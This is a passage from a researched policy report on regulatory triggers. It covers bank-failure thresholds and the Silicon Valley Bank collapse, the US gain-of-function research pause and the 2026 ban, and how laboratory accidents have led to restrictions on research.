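| Still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories, so the thresholds flagged 270 of the 295 failures (92%). Probably few of the other cases were false alarms, since 223 of the banks were still in trouble.

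The warnings came too late to protect the fund. Its median loss on the 270 banks was 27.7% of their assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that had bypassed the rule. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition before they failed, the rule appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Those losses show how far reported capital could be from the truth. If the $1,000 million bank closed with capital of 2% and cost the fund $277 million, its assets raised only about $703 million after costs. Some of the gap would come from selling in a bad market, but much of it would be losses that the bank had not yet recorded. Banks at that time generally wrote down a loan only once a loss had become probable. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent no more than two quarters below the threshold. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the undercapitalized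 category, so regulators first applied the rule to them in a lower category.

Other indicators gave earlier warnings. At the end of 2007, only 16 banks were in the three lowest categories. But at the banks that would later fail, overdue loans and repossessed property already came to 3.2% of assets, compared with 1.0% at healthy banks. The banks that later failed also had 59% of their lending in commercial property, compared with 39% elsewhere. GAO took most of its indicators from research published in the 1990s, so it is less likely to have found a pattern peculiar to this crisis.

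Regulators knew about many of the problems and could have acted on them without the automatic trigger. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among later failures, that share fell to about 22%.

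Enforcement figures may undercount what regulators do. Dan Stipano, a lawyer at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, argued in InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B* that 95% of corrections happen quietly, sometimes after a word from an examiner. The economist Viral Acharya replied that handling corrections quietly also hides poor work from the public. GAO's figures include written informal agreements, so they miss only the least formal pressure, which had not prevented these failures.

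GAO recommended in 2011 that the regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe banking practices. The regulators agreed to consider them. In 2013 they raised the capital thresholds but added no trigger based on anything other than capital.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a failure the trigger missed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 without coming near the thresholds. Its parent company's reported capital at the end of 2022 was 12% of risk-weighted assets, above the average for banks of its size.

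SVB had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Suppose a bank buys a $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year. If new bonds start to pay 4%, the old one will sell for only about $80. But accounting rules let the bank record the bond at its original cost if it intends to keep it until it matures. The $20 loss appears in the bank's capital only if the bank has to sell.

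On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after that. Most deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had good reason to hurry. California's regulator closed the bank before the automatic trigger could have any effect.

Examiners from the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for withdrawals. They noted problems with interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but made no formal finding on it until November 2022. They downgraded the bank in the summer of 2022 and began preparing an enforcement action, which was still unfinished when SVB failed, sixteen months after the findings on withdrawals.

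The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of SVB's failure, blamed the bank's managers first but also said the Fed's own supervision was too deliberative, with examiners continuing to gather evidence and seek consensus. In interviews, staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it. In 2021 examiners told SVB to expect an informal enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they expected that policymakers would not support it. When regulators have discretion over when to act, the amount of evidence they require can therefore increase without any announced change.

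A numerical threshold also contributed to the delay. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its stricter supervisory programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and the higher threshold postponed stricter supervision of the bank by at least three years. As SVB approached the threshold, examiners avoided tightening supervision because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. After SVB crossed it in February 2021, a new team needed months to learn about the bank.

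The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review acknowledges that its staff wrote with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed the diagnosis, arguing that examiners had concentrated on process and the wrong risks rather than being too timid. The record partly supports this. Of the 31 findings open when SVB failed, six concerned withdrawals and one concerned interest rates, while at least a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. But the examiners also did not enforce the most relevant findings, so poor priorities do not explain the whole delay.

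### Would more triggers have helped?

GAO thought so, and in *Bank Supervision* (2024) it asked Congress to require regulators to act on indicators such as interest rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. It pointed to Signature Bank in New York, which also looked well capitalized and failed two days after SVB. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature and runs the deposit insurance fund, first asked the bank in 2018 to improve its planning for withdrawals, and took enforcement action the day before it failed. The two failures cost the fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

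FDIC officials objected that the indicators relevant to one crisis may not matter in the next, and GAO's earlier work supports this objection. In its 2011 analysis, banks that held more bonds and similar securities were less likely to fail, because they could sell them quickly to repay depositors. SVB held an unusually large share of its assets in securities, so a trigger based on that result would have made it look safer. Federal Reserve officials added that precise criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new risks.

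Congress had already tried to widen the range of indicators in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to create early-intervention rules for large banking groups based on other measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. A separate part of the 1991 law covers management, pay and the quality of assets, but amendments in 1994 gave regulators wide discretion over whether to use it. Federal Reserve officials told GAO they had not used it to escalate concerns, and the FDIC had done so three times since January 2018.

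Little has changed since. Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal by February 2026. The Federal Reserve trained examiners in 2025 to write better findings, but in August 2026 it was still reviewing its criteria for moving from criticism to enforcement, two and a half years after agreeing that they needed to be clearer.

### Planned reviews and triggers in other fields

Laws can also set in advance when a regulator must re-examine the evidence, without specifying what it must do afterwards. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that both commit an agency to reopening a rule and produce new evidence for the review. They found 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, by drawing on a legal survey of federal agencies, asking lawyers and officials for more cases, and adding government-wide initiatives.

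Only five of the 32 candidates qualified: air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that agencies had carried out the programmes, or because the programmes made no substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without collecting evidence, or studied the effects of rules without changing them. The search was informal, so five in 32 is not a reliable success rate, but it does show that promised reviews often could not be confirmed or led to no substantive changes.

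The air quality programme shows that a legal deadline can lead a regulator to review its limits, even if late. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. The EPA repeatedly missed the deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But it completed reviews for all six, tightening some limits and relaxing others. It changed the standard for airborne particles three times, as research showed that the smallest particles did the most harm.

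In aviation, the trigger is an accident rather than a date. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, independently of the agency that certifies aircraft. It cannot order changes, but the authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule.

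Public land agencies have made more specific promises, but the results have been weaker. In a 2012 article, Nie and Schultz examined three plans in depth, covering salmon in the Columbia River, oil and gas drilling on federal land, and the protection of an endangered species' habitat. Each plan included triggers, but none specified in advance how monitoring results would be used in management. Whether anyone could enforce the promised response depended on the laws involved and on how precisely the agency had written the trigger. Because the article covers only three chosen cases, it cannot show how often such triggers fire.

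### Automatic or discretionary?

The best argument for automatic triggers is that they make it harder to postpone an unpopular decision. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day rule helped state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to hold off. Predictability also has benefits that aren't included in the loss figures. Banks keep extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and potential buyers have time to examine a failing bank and bid more for it. However, the prospect of closure can scare off investors who might have rescued the bank. Some officials also thought large banks were still more likely to get help or extra time.

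An automatic trigger works only as well as its indicator, and capital was a late indicator in 2008 and a misleading one in 2023. Companies can also make the measured risk look lower without reducing the actual risk, as SVB did by changing the assumptions in its own risk models. Adding triggers would catch more failing banks but would also force some healthy ones to take costly measures.

The evidence supports automatic triggers as a backstop, with regulators free to act earlier. But it doesn't support relying on them to do so, because bank examiners often had warnings and did not act on them. Nobody has tested whether automatic triggers based on early indicators would do better, because the rule that would have introduced them for large banks never took effect.

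One possible compromise is to give the regulator a deadline for deciding whether to act. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement whenever a bank leaves a serious problem uncorrected for a full examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to pursue it. The rule applies to any kind of problem examiners identify, so nobody has to predict the cause of the next crisis. It would have forced a decision about Signature Bank as early as 2019, though the examiners could still have decided to wait.

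## What set off the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding, and what did it change?

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped funding some research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Unlike bank regulators, who had capital thresholds for deciding when to intervene, it had no comparable threshold for this research. It acted after a long dispute over two influenza studies and a series of accidents in its own laboratories, although none of the accidents involved the kind of research it stopped funding. The pause lasted 38 months. The review process that replaced it examined only four projects, and in July 2026 a new policy barred all federal funding for "dangerous" work.

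### What counts as gain-of-function research

Taken literally, gain of function means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), such changes often occur in nature, and scientists can also induce them. Governments worry about a small part of this work, mainly experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say these experiments help with vaccines and surveillance and show how viruses might evolve. Opponents fear that an altered pathogen could escape or that someone could misuse the published results, and argue that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

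Officials have given the worrying part of gain-of-function research several names, including "gain-of-function research of concern" and "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and each policy has defined it differently. A scientist can therefore be right to call a project gain-of-function research even if, as its funder says, no restriction applies to it.

### The H5N1 dispute

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done a related study. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had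 supported both projects, but the dispute began only when the scientists had finished the work and wanted to publish it.

On 20 December 2011 the government's advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* leave out details that would help others repeat the experiments. A month later 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which they extended to a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The journals published both in full.

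The government responded to the dispute with more reviews. Its March 2012 policy required agencies to check regularly whether the research they funded could be misused. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven categories of experiment. In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals through the air, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, from its preparedness office, ASPR. Neither measure stopped any category of research.

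### The laboratory accidents of June and July 2014

Three incidents at federal laboratories became public in just over three weeks. In June, CDC staff found that one of the agency's laboratories had sent live anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. About 80 employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill.

On 1 July a worker found old vials labelled as smallpox in a cold-storage room that the FDA used on NIH's campus in Maryland. At least two contained live virus. An international agreement allows only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia to keep the virus.

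On 11 July the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a milder bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory earlier that year. The recipients had reported the problem in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear of it until July. The CDC temporarily closed its influenza and anthrax laboratories and stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories.

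None of the three incidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, yet the White House cited recent biosafety incidents when it announced the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) attributes the pause to the H5N1 debate and the accidents together. The two kinds of warning concerned different parts of the risk:

*chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads widely*

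The H5N1 studies suggested that an altered virus could have a high chance of spreading widely after a laboratory infection, while the accidents cast doubt on assurances that expert laboratories kept such infections very rare. In late 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated both risks. They assumed two infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year) and a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread widely, which gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that general accident rates did not apply to laboratories with his precautions, and that the true risk was far smaller.

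Critics also had a specific demand ready when the accidents happened. On 14 July a group of scientists that included Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed. The accidents probably prompted the government to act in 2014, but its choice of what to restrict came from the older dispute. Without that dispute, the obvious response to mislabelled vials and live anthrax would have been better laboratory safety, which the CDC was already pursuing.

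### What the pause covered

According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Agencies could still fund studies of naturally occurring viruses unless they expected those studies to have one of these effects.

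The pause restricted federal funding, so the government could not use it to stop experiments paid for by companies, foundations or other countries. It asked the researchers running those experiments to pause voluntarily.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the pause initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, put the totals at 21 projects and 10 exemptions in 2017. By either count, 11 projects remained under restriction. The exemptions show that the first definition covered a good deal of work the government wanted to continue. They do not establish that the original signal was a false alarm for those projects, because agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

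A paused project did not necessarily lose its grant. Two influenza projects kept theirs and used the money for other research.

Officials and critics also disagreed about what the definition included. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Part of the work was altering viruses related to SARS. NIH decided in 2016 that the pause did not apply. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know argues in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an NIH committee had vetted the project only informally.

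NIH attached a numerical trigger to the grant. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and tell the agency at once. In 2021 NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to promptly report a result that should have led to a review. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. Such a trigger is of limited use if the funder depends on the researchers to report that they have crossed it.

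After the Covid-19 pandemic began, some politicians and scientists argued that the pause should have covered the project. NIH maintained that the project had not met the criteria. Lawrence Tabak, the agency's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not the regulated one.

### How the pause ended

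The government used the pause to decide what rules should follow it. NSABB commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The board completed its recommendations in mid-2016, and the White House issued guidance for agencies based on them on 9 January 2017. On 19 December 2017, HHS published its own review framework and NIH lifted the pause.

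Study and consultation took about 20 months, the White House guidance took another 7, and the department's framework took 11 more. The last two steps together took almost as long as the first, even though the advisers had already reported.

An agency could resume funding only after it had set up a suitable review. HHS, the only agency that had reported funding such research, was also the only one to set up a review. Before October 2014, the research could continue during any delay in writing rules, but during the pause a delay also held up the funding.

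The new framework could apply to any pathogen, not just three kinds of virus, but only if the pathogen was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was likely to cause serious illness or death, and researchers had enhanced at least one of those properties. NIH sent promising proposals for such work to a review group at HHS before deciding whether to fund them.

The review group applied eight criteria, including sound science, benefits that justified the risks, a capable laboratory, and no safer way to answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. But he thought researchers could show that there was no safer way simply by asking a narrow question. For example, only a dangerous experiment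 can show for certain whether one particular bird flu strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets. He doubted that the answer was worth much, because every natural strain is different.

Inglesby would have preferred to see the process working before the pause ended. He also objected that the framework exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses. The microbiologist Paul Duprex welcomed an end to the uncertainty for affected scientists.

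### Why the new review examined only four projects

The HHS group reviewed four projects between 2018 and 2024, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*:

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes; funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses between mammals | Approved with changes; funds released in 2019 |
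| 2019 | Centres for influenza research and surveillance | Enhanced-pathogen work rejected; the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not made public | Enhanced-pathogen work rejected; no part funded |

The first two had passed scientific review in 2013 and were among the projects paused in 2014. Their researchers then waited about five years for the release of funds.

The total may be small because few scientists propose work of this kind. NSABB had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and HHS designed the framework for that subset. Some scientists may also have held back proposals because they expected a long review. Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the wider American system in Senate testimony as arguably the most rigorous in the world.

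The other explanation is that the criteria for entering the review were too narrow. HHS saw only the proposals that its funding agencies referred, and the agencies had to judge whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department develop and document a standard for that phrase. Without one, two officials could reach different judgments about the same proposal while both following the rules. NSABB also advised the government that year to widen the definition of an enhanced pathogen.

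Only 2 of the 11 paused projects that had no exemption reached the new review. Some of the other nine may have ended, changed their plans or fallen outside the new definition for good reason, so the figures cannot show how many risky projects escaped review. But the two projects referred later both had their enhanced-pathogen work refused, so the review was not a formality. Deciding which projects to review was the harder problem, and outsiders could not check the proposals that agencies had kept out.

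### From a wider review to a ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would have lowered the threshold for review a year later. A pathogen that could spread widely would have needed to cause only moderate to severe disease to qualify, and the researchers' own institutions would have shared responsibility for reviewing projects.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, described how the agency would carry out the order. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate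 oversight, and suspend the others at least until a new policy took effect.

The suspensions reached further than the 2014 pause. They affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The suspended work also included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Critics regard these cases as false alarms, and their argument is stronger here than for the influenza projects of 2014.

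The order's deadline of 2 September 2025 passed without a new policy. The administration released one on 28 July 2026, dated 20 July, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, weakening the protection vaccines give, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

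Research that only "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes may receive funding if a new independent board finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous work. The distinction depends on likelihood, but the policy gives no figures. Experts might reasonably disagree about whether a 5% chance of making a bacterium resistant to a useful drug was a "substantial risk". Reviewers should also weigh the research's value for developing treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, according to a footnote, so even the ban leaves room for judgement.

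The policy also tries to fix a weakness in how the old system identified projects for review. Lead researchers must certify in writing whether their work could fall under the rules, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, its leader must stop work and notify the funder within 24 hours. Penalties include losing current grants and up to five years without federal life sciences funding. Institutions that receive such funding must also report relevant work funded by other sources, but a general ban on private projects would need a new law.

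The policy bars purely computational research only if the work involves a foreign institution, country or person that the government considers a concern. A White House group will instead monitor developments in artificial intelligence and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The government has barred some laboratory work in advance while taking a monitor-first approach to software that might help design such work.

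### Arguments over the 2026 policy

Supporters say a clear ban was overdue. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, critics had argued for years that earlier policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. If a single accident could start a pandemic, waiting for stronger evidence of danger makes little sense.

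The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted by Martonicz (2026) in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. The referral problem under the 2017 framework is a fair answer to her question, though it is a stronger reason to improve the review than to impose a ban.

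Lipsitch has long wanted tighter control, but he said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that this policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Researchers may avoid harmless work if they cannot predict how officials will apply the policy, and a lenient board could approve nearly everything.

News reports gave mid-November 2026 as the start date. The board was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, but another passage in the policy gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met the November deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, so the suspensions have no fixed end date.

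### How long each step took

The decision delay for the 2014 pause depends heavily on which warning it is measured from. Nobody can calculate a meaningful detection delay, because the H5N1 studies caused no known injury and similar research had no clear starting date.

| Restriction | Clock starts | Decision | Decision delay | Implementation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | NSABB's advice on H5N1, 20 December 2011 | 17 October 2014 | 34 months | None for new funding |
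| 2014 pause | Discovery of the anthrax error, 13 June 2014 | 17 October 2014 | 4 months | None for new funding |
| 2025 suspensions | Declaration of the Covid-19 pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 5 May 2025 | 62 months | 44 days, to NIH's June notice |
| 2026 ban | Executive order, 5 May 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 14 months | About 4 months planned |

The change of president explains the timing of the 2025 suspensions better than the pandemic does. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, and no new finding settled the question before the order. The FDA's change of leadership similarly helped to explain its reversal on the Ixchiq vaccine.

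The government could act quickly because it was withholding its own money and did not have to prove in court that an experiment was dangerous, as it might if it tried to ban a product. But funding restrictions are also easy to leave in place. The 2014 pause began four months after the first accident and lasted more than three years, whereas the US pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations lasted ten days. The officials who paused the research first had to agree on what they were trying to restrict, while the vaccine regulators were waiting for a few more case reports.

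## Do laboratory accidents usually lead to restrictions on research?

Most laboratory accidents lead to no restriction on research, although accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 contributed to a pause in funding for a whole kind of research. In 2024, US regulators received 273 reports that a dangerous pathogen or toxin had escaped its containment or exposed a worker, and they suspended no laboratory's registration that year. When authorities do respond to an accident, they usually close the laboratory concerned and let others continue the same work.

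### How often accidents happen

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, news reports and online databases. It identifies 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or misuse of protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

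The review also lists 16 pathogen escapes. Most infected nobody, but in 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long-lasting fever. The leak infected 10,528 people.

The true number of laboratory infections is probably much higher than 309. Workers may not realise that they caught a common disease at work, and laboratories have little reason to publicise their mistakes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that earlier lists are all incomplete, partly because they depend on self-reporting.

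Data from Canada, where licensed laboratories must report such infections to the government, give some idea of the gap. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in about six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in almost 22 years of public sources, so the yearly rate in the Canadian study is around ten times higher.

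Reviews can differ even on famous accidents. Blacksell and colleagues report that two workers at a Beijing laboratory were infected with SARS. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports four, and dates the infections to 2003 instead of 2004.

### What US laboratories must report

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. These "select agents" include anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release includes an exposure at work, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, even if nobody falls ill.

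Very few of these reports involve an illness. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives the figures for 2004 to 2010, and the Federal Select Agent Program has published those for later years:

| Period | Reports of releases | Reports involving an infection or illness |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

Of the 273 reports in 2024, 190 came from laboratories that were not registered to work with select agents. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories often handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. After releases, 945 people received medical checks or treatment. Laboratories also reported nine losses. In one case the laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping.

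A second reporting system covers genetic engineering at institutions that receive NIH money. These institutions must tell NIH about significant accidents within 30 days, and about more serious exposures immediately. The public can see these reports only by requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Many infections fall outside both systems. *Salmonella* caused more than half of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, but it is not a select agent, and the NIH rules apply only if researchers have genetically modified it. No laboratory worker has died from work regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program since the program began in 2003. That record excludes a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009, because the regulations exempt the weakened strain he had been working with.

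### Accidents that closed one laboratory

People caught SARS in three laboratories within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a student fell ill in August 2003 after the SARS virus had contaminated the samples he was using to study another virus. In Taipei, a military researcher caught SARS in December while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else.

The Beijing outbreak was worse. A student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill on 25 March 2004 and infected a nurse and her own mother, and her mother died. Blacksell and colleagues report a total of 11 cases and 747 people exposed. The health ministry announced the outbreak on 22 April and closed the institute the next day.

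The authorities closed all three laboratories, but other laboratories continued to study SARS. China issued national safety regulations for pathogen laboratories in November 2004, and Singapore passed a law on dangerous pathogens in 2005. These rules governed how laboratories worked with pathogens and did not ban SARS research.

In Britain, an escape of foot-and-mouth virus led to wider restrictions on farmers than on researchers. On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed the disease on a Surrey farm a few kilometres from Pirbright, where a research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site. Contaminated wastewater had probably leaked from the site's old, damaged drains. Merial stopped making vaccine within days, and the government banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain.

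At Texas A&M University, restrictions were delayed because the university failed to report an infection. On 9 February 2006, a worker caught *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacteria. Doctors diagnosed her that April, but the university told the CDC only a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had asked for its records. The group then revealed that three other workers had signs of exposure to the bacteria that cause Q fever. On 30 June 2007, the CDC suspended all select agent research at the university. In 2008, the university paid a $1 million penalty.

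Regulators have also closed laboratories without any known infection or escape. In June 2019, CDC inspectors visited the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They found that a new system for decontaminating wastewater had problems and that some staff were not following containment procedures. The CDC halted the institute's select agent work in July, allowed some of it to resume in November and lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2020.

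On 29 April 2025, NIH stopped research at its own high-security laboratory on the same base, which studied Ebola and other dangerous viruses. NIH said the conduct of contract staff had damaged the laboratory's safety culture. News outlets reported an allegation that one worker had put a hole in another's protective equipment.

Regulators therefore seem to care more about whether a laboratory can control its risks than about whether anyone fell ill. Hundreds of exposures in 2024 led to no suspension, but Texas A&M lost its permission after hiding an infection, and the Army institute lost its permission after failing an inspection.

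### Smallpox: from many laboratories to two

The 1978 smallpox death in Birmingham, England, contributed to a much wider restriction. Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August, but her doctors first suspected a reaction to medication, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until 24 August. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

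The government commissioned an inquiry six days after the diagnosis. Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, suggested several ways the virus might have reached Parker but could not establish which was correct. A court dismissed the safety regulator's case against the university, which maintained that it was not at fault. The government received the report in December 1978 but did not publish it until July 1980, because publication might have prejudiced the trial.

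There had been two earlier warnings. A 1966 outbreak affected 73 people, and the first patient was probably another photographer in the same department. In 1973, an infection from a London laboratory led to two deaths, a public inquiry and a new safety code. The Birmingham laboratory nevertheless won approval from the government's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group. Four of the six members of Shooter's inquiry also belonged to that group, so they were partly judging their own group's decision.

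Work at the Birmingham laboratory stopped, and police helped move its smallpox virus to St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London. In February 1979, the health minister Lord Wells-Pestell told the House of Lords (1979) that inspectors were rechecking all 11 laboratories that held the most dangerous human pathogens. The inspectors had already placed restriction orders on two establishments. But he considered the smallpox research at St Mary's important and wanted it to continue, possibly at another site. From 1981, British laboratories had to notify the safety regulator if they held dangerous pathogens.

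The number of laboratories holding smallpox virus was already falling worldwide. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in a history of the eradication campaign, the World Health Organization (WHO) contacted 823 virus laboratories in 1975 to find out which ones had it. In 1976 its member states urged laboratories to destroy any stocks they did not need.

After Parker's death, the WHO asked experts who did not work with the virus whether the research should continue. In February 1979 they concluded that it was justified for at least another three years. Scientists had reported finding viruses very similar to smallpox in animals, which would have meant the disease could return. Those viruses later turned out to be laboratory contaminants. By April 1979 only eight laboratories in seven countries still held smallpox virus, and by the mid-1980s only two did, in Atlanta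 and Moscow.

The accident probably sped up this decline, but eradication made it possible. Once smallpox stopped spreading naturally, doctors had much less need for laboratories that could diagnose it, and the remaining stocks became the most obvious source of a new outbreak. SARS had also stopped spreading by the time of the laboratory infections, but scientists knew far less about it and feared it would return from animals.

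### Dugway: live anthrax in the post

The US military's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah used radiation to kill anthrax spores, then sent them to other laboratories for research and testing detection equipment. On 22 May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland reported that it had grown live anthrax from one of these samples. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out some live spores for about a decade.

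Dugway had tested each batch for surviving spores, but such a test can easily miss a few. If ten surviving spores are spread at random through a batch and technicians test 5% of it, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

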